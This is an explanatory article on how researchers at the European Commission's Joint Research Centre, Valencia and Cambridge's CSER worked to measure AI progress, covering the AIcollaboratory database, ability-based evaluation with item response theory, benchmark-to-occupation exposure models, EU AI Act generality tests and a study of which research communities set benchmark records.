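# Measuring AI progress: the work of the Joint Research Centre in Seville with José Hernández-Orallo and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk

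## Who worked together, and what they wanted to measure

From about 2018 to 2021, researchers in Seville, Valencia and Cambridge worked together, in changing combinations, on how to measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI). The Seville researchers worked for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. The work in Valencia centred on José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València. Most of the Cambridge researchers belonged to the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival. Their main products were a database of AI test results called the AIcollaboratory, a study of the research communities behind 25 popular benchmarks (standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems), and a mapping of AI safety research onto the kinds of AI it deals with.

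### The people and their institutions

The Commission has monitored new technology from Seville since the 1990s. In April 1994 it signed an agreement with the Spanish government to create the Institute for Prospective Technological Studies there, then one of the JRC's eight institutes. *The Joint Research Centre's Institute for Prospective Technological Studies established in Seville* (1994), a notice from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes plans for a system to detect scientific breakthroughs early and alert EU policymakers to them.

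Emilia Gómez came to the Seville site from Universitat Pompeu Fabra (UPF) in Barcelona, where she led a laboratory for music information research. At the JRC she led HUMAINT, a three-year project on how machine learning might affect human behaviour and the welfare of society, as UPF announced in *Emilia Gómez will lead the JRC project HUMAINT*. The project continued beyond its three years, and the European Commission now describes it in *Human behaviour and machine intelligence (HUMAINT)* as an established JRC team that also contributes to EU policy on AI.

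Fernando Martínez-Plumed received his doctorate in Valencia in 2016 and gave Valencia as his only affiliation on the joint papers of 2018. He also had an expert contract with HUMAINT, with a 2018 number, which he acknowledged in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, a paper with Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. By January 2020 he was listing both Valencia and the JRC as affiliations, for instance on *Does AI Qualify for the Job?* (2020), a study of AI and employment with Tolan and colleagues. His page on the conference platform Underline, *Fernando Martínez-Plumed*, lists him as a scientific project officer at the JRC and a member of the Valencia research group.

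Hernández-Orallo had worked for years on how to evaluate intelligence in machines, people and other animals, the subject of his 2017 book *The Measure of All Minds*. CSER lists him as a professor in Valencia and a senior research fellow at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, also in Cambridge, and Spanish and Valencian grants paid for research stays there. On his own website, he now gives his main post as director of research at the Leverhulme Centre, with partial leave from Valencia, and says he has been appointed to the scientific panel of the EU AI Office.

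Hernández-Orallo's regular partners at CSER were Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also had a post at the Leverhulme Centre, and Shahar Avin. Jess Whittlestone, another Cambridge researcher, joined them for a 2020 paper on AI safety.

### AI Watch

The JRC's part in the work grew out of AI Watch, the Commission's service for monitoring the development, uptake and impact of AI in Europe. In April 2018 the Commission published a European strategy on AI, which aimed to raise Europe's technical capacity, prepare for social and economic change, and secure an ethical and legal framework. Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues (2020), in *AI Watch 2019 Activity Report*, credit officials at DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, with the idea that year of an AI observatory, particularly Juha Heikkilä and Cécile Huet. In December 2018 the Commission and the member states followed with a Coordinated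 Plan on AI, and they assigned AI Watch to monitor its implementation. The service started that month, and the JRC developed it with DG CONNECT.

AI Watch mostly followed industrial and research capacity, national strategies, investment, and the use of AI in public services, which had little to do with testing AI systems. It also monitored the evolution of the technology itself, and *AI Watch Methodology to Monitor the Evolution of AI Technologies* (Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez, 2020) proposed the AIcollaboratory for this purpose. AI Watch ran until 2022, and its successor is the Scientific AI Hub (European Commission, *AI Watch*).

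### Who wrote what

The main joint outputs, in order, were these:

- June 2018: *Accounting for the Neglected Dimensions of AI Progress*, by Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, on the costs that performance scores leave out.
- 2018: *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, by Martínez-Plumed, Loe and colleagues, a scheme for tracking how the field changes.
- 2019: *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, a catalogue of features of AI systems that bear on safety.
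- 2020: *AI Watch Methodology*, the JRC report that sets out the plan for the AIcollaboratory.
- 2020: *Tracking AI*, by Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez, a short conference paper on the same database.
- 2020: *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, on which kinds of AI safety research covers.
- July 2021: *Research community dynamics behind popular AI benchmarks*, by Martínez-Plumed, Barredo and colleagues, in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

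Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, who both have ties to Valencia, co-wrote all seven texts. Gómez co-wrote only the two on AIcollaboratory. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the other five, three of them with Avin. So none of the seven has both Gómez and a CSER researcher as co-authors.

In the AI Watch methodology report, Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez announce a "strategic collaboration" between AI Watch and Hernández-Orallo's group, but they list no comparable arrangement with Cambridge. Desruelle and colleagues thank Hernández-Orallo as an outside expert who supported AI Watch in 2019. The JRC's publications repository includes *AI Paradigms and AI Safety*, although most of the paper's authors worked elsewhere. The collaboration seems to have been a set of overlapping working relationships.

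### The money

Two Commission departments, DG CONNECT and the JRC, funded Martínez-Plumed's work on the benchmark study through AI Watch. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, funded his co-authors Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh through grant RFP2-152.

The grant was for the project "Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks". On a grant page posted in 2023, the Future of Life Institute gives the amount as $220,000 and lists only Hernández-Orallo as primary investigator, under the University of Cambridge. CSER lists him and Ó hÉigeartaigh as joint principal investigators on its project page. The money was in use well before 2023. Both men acknowledged it in the 2019 safety survey, and John Burden took up the project's postdoctoral post in July 2020.

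The grant funded research on generality, which is roughly the breadth of what a system can do. CSER illustrates it with a machine translation system, built for one job, and a personal assistant that takes on more and more household tasks. The assistant's breadth may bring risks that the translator lacks. The investigators planned to ask how to define generality, how it relates to computing resources and risk, and whether a general system of limited capability is safer than a narrow but more capable one. Answering these questions requires measuring capability and breadth separately, which was of interest to both CSER, as a risk research centre, and a Commission monitoring service.

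The two sources of funding overlapped. *Tracking AI*, which describes a Commission database and has no CSER author, acknowledges support from both the European Commission and the Future of Life Institute. Spanish and Valencian public funds also supported much of the work, and the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research also supported the 2019 safety survey.

### The EPAI workshop

Members of all three groups organised one event together, the first International Workshop on Evaluating Progress in Artificial Intelligence (EPAI 2020). It was scheduled for 30 August 2020 as part of the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Santiago de Compostela. The organisers were Gómez, Martínez-Plumed and Giuditta De Prato for the JRC, Ó hÉigeartaigh for CSER, and Hernández-Orallo for Valencia. AI Watch had planned it as the start of a yearly series of research workshops on AI evaluation.

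The organisers of EPAI 2020 wrote in their call for papers that measuring a leading system on a narrow task is useful and fairly easy, but that relating such results to more general AI and to its effects on society is difficult. They invited new benchmarks, comparisons of existing ones, forecasts, and studies of AI's effect on employment. They wanted psychologists and philosophers of science to take part, as well as computer scientists.

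The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) describes the workshop as the first concerted effort to settle how best to evaluate overall progress in AI. The agenda dates from the same month as the workshop, so its description is better evidence of how little organised work existed than of anything the participants achieved.

### Why a record score says little about the next task

A *task* is a unit of work that researchers train or test an AI system on, such as recognising objects in images. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of scored test items for comparing systems on a task. The *state of the art* (SOTA) is the best result reported on a benchmark by a given date. A *capability*, or ability, is an underlying competence that researchers infer from results on many tasks, and that predicts success on tasks the system has not yet tried.

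Even if a robot holds the record for finding its way around one hospital, a health ministry cannot tell from that whether it could work in a second hospital with a different floor plan and older lifts. In *The Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez-Plumed, Loe and colleagues write that a separate system for each of many buildings would not convince anyone that AI has good navigation skills. They add that the robot may depend on sensors in the building, or on the phones of the people inside it, so that part of the skill lies outside the robot. They also note that success in a virtual building is not the same as success in a real one.

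Governments in general share the ministry's problem. Studies of AI and jobs and analyses of AI's risks both start from assumptions about what AI can do. But Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez write that policymakers have "no way of assessing what AI systems can do", because even specialists struggle to predict whether a success can be repeated after a small change in the data, the level of uncertainty, the computing power or the research team.

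Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues point out that a benchmark can be a poor measure of its subject. Their example is the Winograd Schema challenge, which requires a system to work out what a pronoun refers to but turned out to test only part of commonsense reasoning. They also warn that once a benchmark becomes a target, researchers have a reason to specialise their systems for it at the expense of generality. Record scores may then rise because systems are better fitted to the test.

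The group's proposed remedy goes back to Hernández-Orallo (2016), who contrasted the traditional evaluation of AI by tasks with evaluation by abilities. The model is psychological testing. Nobody observes a person's numerical ability directly; psychologists estimate it from answers to many questions and then use it to predict answers to others. The statistical tool for this is item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test-taker and the properties of each question together. In a common version, the probability of a correct answer is

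P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the question, and a its discrimination, that is, how sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. If ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. With a = 1 and ability two units above difficulty, it rises to about 88%. In *Tracking AI* the authors carry the idea over to AI, with systems as test-takers and capabilities as the hidden variables that connect systems to tasks.

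θ is appealing because, unlike a record, it can be used to predict performance on questions outside the test. But estimating it requires results from many systems on many overlapping tasks, and the prediction holds only if the new task draws on the same ability and its difficulty is known. The hospital robot's score meets neither condition. The researchers concede that AI research lacked both the tools and the data to do what psychologists do, and the AIcollaboratory was their attempt to start gathering the data.

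### What a score costs

The collaborators wanted to measure something else that a record leaves out: the resources behind it. Martínez-Plumed, Avin and colleagues, who included Miles Brundage and Allan Dafoe of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, list eight: data, knowledge, software, hardware, human manipulation, computation, network and time. In the simplest case, the value of a system to a user is the benefit of its performance minus the cost of each resource:

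U = B(ψ) − Σ C(r)

Here ψ stands for performance, r for the quantity of a resource, and C for that resource's cost function. Users have different resources. A large technology company may welcome a modest speed-up that demands far more computing power, while a start-up may have no use for it. Where no single value function fits everyone, the researchers instead use the *Pareto front*, the set of systems that no other system beats on one dimension without doing worse on another. An advance counts as progress if it pushes the front outwards, for example by matching an earlier score with less data.

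They tried this on DeepMind's game-playing systems, comparing playing strength, computation and the skill of the human players each system had learned from. AlphaGo Zero displaced the earlier AlphaGo Fan from the front because it played better, used less computation and needed no human games. AlphaZero was not on the front. They still call it a breakthrough because it mastered chess and shogi as well as Go, but their three dimensions did not measure generality.

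They account for generality indirectly, by separating the one-off cost of building a system from the cost of adapting it to each new use. Early speech recognisers, for example, needed hours of customisation for every user, while later ones needed none. As the number of uses grows, adaptation makes up most of the average cost, so it can be worth spending more at the start on a system that transfers easily. The same reasoning applies to the hospital problem, where a robot that must be rebuilt for each building may be a bad purchase even if it holds the record.

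The same framework was also useful for Cambridge's concerns. If a powerful capability needs very few resources, malicious actors can obtain it too, and a chart of performance against the resources used could give some warning of that.

By the researchers' count, none of the papers behind the five DeepMind systems reported the hardware used, and neither did the papers behind the twenty entries they tabulated for Atari video games. They often had to estimate computation roughly from the method or from later papers. Anyone who wanted to compare AI systems on more than their scores would first have to collect this kind of information from published work, and much of it was missing.

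## The AIcollaboratory: a database of AI systems, tests and results

The JRC and Valencia researchers built the AIcollaboratory to collect published AI results in one place, and eventually to work out from them what AI systems can do. Several public trackers of AI results already existed, but in *Tracking AI*, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found them all limited. Some covered only parts of AI, some had stopped or had no stable institution behind them, and some aimed more to improve AI research than to understand it. The new database would draw on these trackers and cover the whole field, with room for results from people and animals too.

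### Collecting the results

Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Gómez (2020), in *Methodology to Monitor the Evolution of AI Technologies*, planned to check collections of benchmarks and competitions periodically for new tasks, new entrants and new scores. They had three main sources:

- Papers With Code, an open website of machine-learning papers and benchmark results, which released its raw data in weekly files under a licence that allowed reuse.
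- The AI metrics project of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights organisation, which kept its data and code in a public notebook.
- OpenML, a platform where researchers share datasets, algorithms and experiments, and from which other programs can fetch data directly.

Where a source offered no such access, the researchers would scrape its web pages. They also listed smaller sources they might add, such as a Swedish ranking of chess computers, a collection of speech recognition error rates, and the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition with tests drawn from research on animal cognition.

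The EFF data were already old. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) gathered results from the literature and merged in several earlier lists, but the project was active only during 2017. The sources also overlapped. *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021), which used the same collection of benchmarks, lists the EFF's data among those that Papers With Code had already absorbed. The same result could therefore be retrieved twice, perhaps with the system's name spelled differently. The methodology report says that everything retrieved had to be cleaned and restructured, but it gives no rules for doing so.

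### One result, step by step

The database stores each result under three headings: WHO (the system), WHAT (the task) and HOW (the testing apparatus). For example, a neural network might correctly label 95% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten categories. The network gets an entry under WHO, with any known details of its design, date and hardware. CIFAR-10 goes under WHAT, and the testing procedure, such as which images the testers held back from training, goes under HOW. The score of 95%, with "accuracy" as its metric, links the three entries. If the same network later takes another test, the database can reuse its WHO entry.

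HOW can determine whether two scores are comparable. In Eckersley and Nasser's data on Atari video games, some scores come from games that open with up to 30 idle moves, and others from games that start from a position reached by an expert human player. A table with columns only for the system and the game would mix the two kinds of score.

The design also allowed for recording the resources discussed in the previous section, such as computation and data. The researchers planned to include these whenever the original papers reported them, but their own earlier count had shown that papers seldom did.

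The database then groups tests and systems into hierarchies. CIFAR-10 belongs to image classification, which belongs to computer vision, but a user may prefer to file it under an ability such as visual processing. The network may be grouped with others that use similar techniques or with others from the same company. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues held that no single hierarchy is the true one and expected the hierarchies to change as people understood intelligence better, so the database allows several at once. Each link can carry a source and a weight between 0 and 1, which let a user see who classified a benchmark as a test of common sense, for example, and to what extent it counts as one. A statement such as "AI is improving at common sense" therefore depends on the hierarchy used.

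Finally, the user filters the data and plots them. In one example from Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, the user selects image classification and sees how different systems did on CIFAR, MNIST (handwritten digits) and other benchmarks. In another, the user follows a single benchmark over time, with its best systems and the Pareto front. The second plot is easier to interpret because the first combines several metrics, so two points at the same height may not mean the same thing.

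### From results to abilities

On 25 November 2019 the prototype held 1,800 agents (the database's term for AI systems), 581 tasks and 6,720 results, an average of fewer than four results per agent. The results covered at most 0.64% of the more than one million possible pairings of agent and task. Much of this gap was unavoidable, since nobody tests a chess program on translation, but it made the systems' abilities much harder to estimate.

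The researchers based their case for connecting systems to tasks on item response theory, whose formula, given in the previous section, converts the gap between ability θ and difficulty b into a probability of success. Suppose every task has discrimination a = 1. A system with ability θ = 1 succeeds on a task of difficulty b = 0 with probability 0.73, but so does a system with ability 3 on a task of difficulty 2, so these two scores don't show which system is more able. If both systems also attempt a task of difficulty 1, the weaker one succeeds half the time and the stronger one 88% of the time. Comparing systems this way requires shared tasks, or at least chains of them, and a database with so few results per system contains few.

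The form of the data was also a problem, because the formula gives the chance of success on a single item, whereas benchmark papers usually report a total or an average. An accuracy of 95% at least summarises right and wrong answers, but a video game score of 5,000 points is not a probability. Martínez-Plumed had already applied item response theory to machine-learning classifiers, but using results for individual test items.

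In 2020 the AIcollaboratory prototype was a catalogue of results, accompanied by a theory of abilities that had not been applied to them. Neither *Tracking AI* nor the methodology report contains an estimate of ability, difficulty or discrimination for any system or task.

### From benchmarks to jobs

The ability layer did prove useful in research on employment. Progress at the board game Go has no direct bearing on any ordinary job, but playing Go takes memory and planning, which many jobs also require. Tolan and colleagues, a group of JRC researchers with Hernández-Orallo, used such shared abilities to connect 328 AI benchmarks to 119 occupations.

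The researchers started with 59 work tasks, such as lifting people, reading letters and negotiating. They took the importance of each task in each occupation from two worker surveys and O*NET, a US database of occupations. They then drew 14 cognitive abilities from psychology, animal research and AI, treating two abilities as separate if a system could conceivably master one and fail at the other. Six annotators marked which abilities each work task absolutely required, discussed the results and repeated the exercise. An ability counted as required if at least two annotators had marked it. A group of AI researchers judged which abilities the benchmarks absolutely required.

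The abilities in this model came from expert judgement, not from statistical estimates based on test results. Tolan and colleagues also concluded that they could not compare progress on different benchmarks, because the metrics differ and scores move in jumps. They therefore measured research activity instead of test results, by counting the documents that mentioned each benchmark in AI Topics, a collection of research papers and media articles kept by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.

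An occupation's exposure to AI is then a weighted sum:

exposure = Σ (weight of the ability in the job × AI research activity on that ability)

The weights for each job add up to one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research activity is 0.20 for visual processing and 0.02 for sensorimotor interaction, which includes handling objects. A person who sorts offensive images and needs only visual processing has an exposure of 0.20. A surgeon who needs both abilities equally has an exposure of 0.11. The surgeon's score is lower because AI would have to handle objects well in addition to seeing well.

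Office clerks, doctors and teachers were more exposed to AI than cleaners, waiters and shop salespeople, and exposure tended to rise with wages. Most of this exposure came through abilities for dealing with ideas, such as comprehension, attention and search, and forming concepts. Tolan and colleagues thought AI was more likely to help workers in the more exposed occupations than to replace them, at least in the short and medium term, and did not treat exposure as a forecast of job losses.

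In *Does AI Qualify for the Job?*, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also used an earlier version of the model in reverse, starting from jobs to identify the research that would affect them. They found very low correlations between the benchmarks that work tasks called for and those that attracted the most activity. For AI to affect office clerks, for example, they suggested more work on data extraction, question answering and social interaction. But some of the mismatch may come from their strict annotation rule. Vision was a busy research area, but the annotators often did not count it as necessary for work because, for example, a blind person can read a manual in Braille.

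The weakest part of the model is probably its inference from activity to capability. Tolan and colleagues acknowledge that breakthroughs do not always come where researchers put in the most effort. They checked their document counts against Google searches and found a moderate correlation of 0.43, or 0.68 when they left out benchmarks that hardly anyone searched for. This supports using the counts to measure attention, but provides little evidence of what AI can do.

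Some of the counts also look odd. Go accounts for about 17% of the hits on average, compared with 3% for the image benchmark ImageNet. Go's share fell slightly between 2008 and 2018, even though DeepMind's AlphaGo made the game world news in 2016. One reason may be that the search also picked up the English verb "go".

### What became of the plans

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues planned to update the database every year and publish an annual report on AI progress. They also planned two workshops a year, one at a major AI conference and one at the JRC, where researchers would examine the data together. They warned that many such projects fail to attract enough momentum, funding or users and soon stop. In *Tracking AI* they argued that their own would be different because its place in AI Watch "ensures future stability and continuity".

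According to *Transparency & oversight*, an AI Watch page last updated in November 2025, the JRC was still running the AI Watch website as a hub for its research on AI. Some of the planned analysis did appear. AI Watch lists a report on the maturity of various AI technologies, another on indicators of AI's development, and the study of benchmark communities covered in the next section, but no annual series based on the database. In May 2026, AI Watch's *AI Collaboratory* page still described the database as a tool under development.

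The largest source, Papers With Code, has gone too. Its owner, Meta, retired it in July 2025, according to *Papers With Code alternative* (2026), a page by the rival tracker CodeSOTA. The old address now leads to a list of popular papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, and the leaderboards have disappeared. The data up to the closure remain public, according to the education company Coursera, so researchers can still study the historical record but cannot extend it from the same source.

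Niels, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, is working on a revival. He uses AI agents to read papers and build the leaderboards, which removes much of the labour that made such trackers hard to maintain. He has started with well-known papers and checks the results himself, so his time may become the next bottleneck.

The researchers were right about the danger but too optimistic that a seemingly stable host would prevent it. Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies, closed its tracker. AI Watch, a Commission service, kept its website but, as far as its own list shows, did not produce the annual series.

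### The same aim today

Other organisations also collect results. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* describes EveryEvalEver, a project led by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere. The project offers a common format for reporting benchmark scores and a shared database with more than 22,000 results. It addresses much the same problem as the HOW heading, which is that differences in settings and reporting often make scores impossible to compare. Epoch AI, a research group, avoids part of this problem by running evaluations itself and publishing the data. It also combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single scale is convenient for following the overall pace of progress, but it cannot show that a model is good at mathematics and poor at navigation.

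Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed have continued to work on separate abilities, and have brought that work back to the JRC in response to the EU AI Act, which places obligations on providers of "general-purpose" AI models. Under the Act, a model counts as general-purpose only if it displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. After EU legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the JRC began an internal study with two external experts, which led to a 2024 report with Hernández-Orallo as first author. The JRC then assembled a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six published studies.

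One of these, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), proposes a test of generality. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo are co-authors, and Gómez is one of the editors. Burden and colleagues start with the same 14 abilities as the jobs model and keep the four they consider most relevant: attention and search, comprehension and expression, conceptualisation and learning, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

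To measure these abilities, they recommend ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels), a set of more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model applies written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands. The evaluators give the questions to the AI model under test. The model's score for an ability is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time. When calculating success at a given level, the evaluators leave out questions that demand more than that level of any other ability, so that, for example, a failure of reasoning does not count as a failure of comprehension.

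The 50% mark corresponds to the point in item response theory where ability equals difficulty, but here the difficulty comes from the content of the question, before any AI model has answered it. Two models can therefore answer different questions and still be placed on the same scale. This greatly reduces the need for overlapping results, a need the AIcollaboratory could not meet. The method also works with answers to individual questions.

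The ratings also help predict whether an AI model will answer a question correctly. Burden and colleagues report that a predictor trained on them routinely scored 0.85 or more on a standard measure called AUROC. A score of 0.85 means that, if the model will get one question right and another wrong, the predictor gives the first a higher chance of success 85% of the time. This is close to what the collaborators wanted in 2020, although answering benchmark questions is still very different from doing a day's work in an office or a hospital.

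GPT-3.5-Turbo averaged 2.30 across the four abilities, GPT-4o averaged 3.90, and OpenAI's o1, the strongest model tested, averaged 5.33. Burden and colleagues leave the legal threshold to policymakers, but suggest that 4.0 would match intuitions about which models are general-purpose. They give GPT-4o as an example of a model that would qualify, although its average of 3.90 is slightly below that threshold.

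A threshold of 4.0 would also be hard to reconcile with one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that precede the legal articles. Under that recital, models count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on large amounts of data in the usual way. The smallest Llama model in the study has about a billion parameters and scored 1.61. A rule based on size is much easier to apply, but it would probably cover many models that the ability test would exclude.

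Burden and colleagues would like each level of the scale to correspond to a share of people, so that one person in a thousand could answer a question at level 3 and one in 100,000 a question at level 5. Nobody can recruit enough people to check the highest levels directly, so the researchers propose to extrapolate from easier questions and to seek out experts. Since o1 was already above level 5, the scale would have the least human evidence at the levels the strongest models reach.

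In a companion study, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) ask when a modified model has changed enough to count as a new one. One of their answers is to compare its ability profile before and after the change, though they found it difficult to say how large a difference should matter. A different study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* uses principal components analysis, which finds the main patterns in how scores vary together, to reduce results from many existing benchmarks to a few underlying measures of capability. It uses these measures to look for the most advanced models, an approach closer to the original idea of the AIcollaboratory.

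These are the experts' proposals and do not represent the Commission's position. However, the experts' work informed the Commission's guidelines on which providers have obligations under the Act, according to the Joint Research Centre's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025).

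## Which research communities set benchmark records

Papers With Code, the AIcollaboratory's largest source, linked scores to the papers that reported them. Pablo Barredo, Martínez-Plumed, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh used these links to study who set the records. *The Scientometrics of AI Benchmarks* (Barredo et al., 2020) presented a first version at the EPAI workshop, covering more than twenty benchmarks. The journal version followed in 2021, with Martínez-Plumed as first author. Its main finding was that research communities were more likely to improve a record if they combined universities with companies, spanned several institutions, or persevered.

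### From scores to communities

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues analysed 25 popular benchmarks with about 2,000 results, an average of 80 per benchmark. The AIcollaboratory prototype had only about 12 results per task, too little data to show much about competition between research groups. The benchmarks included CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, and SQuAD 1.1, which tests whether a system can answer questions about a passage of text. The researchers also cite datasets for translation, speech recognition, Atari games and recognising human actions in video, so the selection seems to cover much of machine learning.

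Studies of scientific collaboration usually link two people if they have written a paper together. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues looked for links beyond co-authorship, so two researchers could belong to the same community without having written together. The team classed a community as hybrid if it included both universities and companies. They then explored hypotheses about how communities react to their own and others' results, and compared activity, efficiency and jumps in performance.

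Jumps are hard to compare between benchmarks. A gain of one percentage point means much more when the record is 98% than when it is 50%, and some benchmarks don't use percentages at all. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, later offered a simple solution, which was to divide each jump by the benchmark's total progress so far:

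r = (new record − previous record) / (latest record − first record)

Suppose the records on a benchmark were 60, 70, 72 and 80. Total progress is 20 points, and each jump is scored as a share of that total, so the three jumps score 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If another team later reaches 100, total progress doubles and the first jump's score falls to 0.25. On a benchmark where the record has only ever risen by one point, a jump of half a point also scores 0.5. Any ranking of communities by the size of their jumps therefore depends on how the jumps are scored.

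### Who improved the records

According to Ott and colleagues' summary of the 2021 study, long-term hybrid communities dominated both the SOTA front (the sequence of records over time) and the jumps along it. Most of these communities consisted of American or Asian universities working with large technology companies such as Google or Facebook. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues write that an improved record became a "watershed" for many members of a community.

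Hybrid, multi-institution and persevering communities all did better, but these characteristics overlap. A hybrid community contains at least one university and one company, so it always spans at least two institutions, and a community that lasts for years has more time to gain partners. The three findings are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if they were independent.

### Does partnership produce records?

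The researchers observed communities that had formed on their own, so money or computing power could explain both who joined a hybrid community and who succeeded. The study therefore doesn't show that a university would set more records by finding a corporate partner.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose well-funded teams set a record in 30% of their attempts and poorly funded teams in 5%, whether or not they belong to a hybrid community. If well-funded teams make 80% of the attempts in hybrid communities but only 20% elsewhere, hybrid communities will set a record in 25% of their attempts and other communities in 10%, a difference due entirely to funding.

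Resources probably matter. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 JRC review of published criticism of benchmarks, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues cite research showing that industry's share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They also note that current benchmark tasks tend to need a lot of data, which favours companies with large datasets and computing infrastructure. Access to these resources may be what a university gains from a partnership. If so, the partnership helps, but a public computing grant might help just as much.

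Perseverance raises a similar problem. If every attempt has a 10% chance of setting a record, a community that tries five times has a 41% chance of at least one success, even if it learns nothing along the way. Success may also cause perseverance, since a group that holds a record has a reason to continue and may find it easier to attract partners. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare teams with similar resources, or follow the same teams before and after they found a partner. Comparing resources would require details of hardware and computation, which papers seldom reported.

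The data also had gaps. Ott and colleagues chose 20 datasets at random and checked 365 of the papers that cited them. Fourteen contained record results. At that rate, the full collection of 7,595 papers would contain about 291 papers with records, of which Papers With Code had 95, or roughly a third. With only 14 such papers in the sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half.

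A missing result can also change who appears to hold the record. If the database lacks a score of 92%, a later score of 91% may look like a new record. Ott and colleagues cite an analysis that found most of the omitted papers had few citations. If those papers came mainly from small, less well-known teams, the 2021 study would overstate the success of large communities. Coverage may have been better for the study's 25 benchmarks, though, because they were popular.

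Ott and colleagues compared 20 widely used datasets with 20 that few researchers had used. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading university or company, compared with a fifth of the others. Choosing popular benchmarks therefore probably biased the 2021 study towards tests created by the kinds of institution that also compete for records. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues warn against extrapolating their results beyond the popular machine-learning benchmarks they selected. They suggest extending the method to robotics and other areas of AI, and combining it with studies of publications and citations.

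### How the Commission presented the study

The European Commission's AI Watch drew stronger conclusions in *AI research* (2021). It stated that hybrid communities seemed the most likely to create breakthroughs and therefore "tend to lead the innovation". It also said that the presence of technology giants made a community more likely to beat existing results. The study found an association, which does not establish that the giants caused the success, and a benchmark record is only one kind of innovation. AI Watch left out the warning against extrapolation.

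Barredo and colleagues used the word "breakthroughs" in the abstract of the workshop paper, but the journal abstract has "performance jumps" instead. The second term is better because a record can rise through a new idea, a larger computer or careful adjustment to the test. The Commission's news article uses "breakthroughs" again.

According to the article, careers and project funding may come to depend on a benchmark as it gains influence. Very fast progress can be a sign of overfitting, the over-specialisation that the collaborators had warned of in 2018. Researchers then replace the benchmark with a harder one, and the cycle begins again. AI Watch said the study's main conclusion was that breakthroughs should be judged on several dimensions, so that innovative work gets credit as well as small improvements to a score.

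### The value of results below the record

The collaborators first argued for measuring more dimensions in their 2018 paper on the neglected costs of AI. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues examined error rates over time on MNIST, the benchmark of handwritten digits. After 2014, a cluster of systems made more errors than people did, although earlier systems had already reached the human level, so the newer systems contributed nothing if judged by error rate alone.

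The researchers then plotted 22 MNIST papers by error and power consumption. Most systems were still behind the Pareto front, the line of best trade-offs between the two. Some specialised chips were on it because their designers had aimed for low power use. A slightly less accurate chip of this kind could be the better choice for a battery-powered device.

Results on the Atari video games were similar. An early, simple system called Best Linear was on the Pareto front for score and computation, presumably because it needed so little computation. The researchers say that developers working on these games paid little attention to computation at first and later focused more on efficiency, a change that a chart of record scores would not show.

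Drawing the front takes some care, because a straight line between two systems on the chart can be misleading. If a user alternates between systems A and B, average performance will lie halfway between theirs, but the user has to pay to train both, so the cost is the sum of the two. The line is realistic for the Atari games, where the user could train A on half of the games and B on the other half, and the cost would also be about halfway between.

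Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also saw value in some systems slightly behind the front. One such system might let users choose their own balance between cost and performance by changing a setting. Another might use a radically different approach, which could become important if the dominant one stalls. Eriksson and colleagues describe research by Koch and Peterson suggesting that approaches have become less diverse. Several methods, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks that reward accuracy, which deep learning can reliably increase with scale. They argue that improving a proven method is safer than trying a new one when publication depends on record accuracy.

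The finding about hybrid communities concerns records, and a university group without a corporate partner may set few of them and still find a more efficient method or continue work on an alternative approach. The 2018 paper recommends that small players concentrate on work that needs fewer resources, much of which would count as failure in a ranking by records.

### What records reveal about progress

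Ott and colleagues extended the study of records from 25 benchmarks to 3,765, covering computer vision and language processing. They gave the number as 1,688 in what seems to be an earlier abstract. Only about half of the 3,765 had results from three or more points in time, so many of them had never had much competition.

For 654 benchmarks with a long enough history, the researchers sorted the record curves by shape. Since some benchmarks use several metrics, there were 1,079 curves:

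| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little further progress | 378 | 35% |
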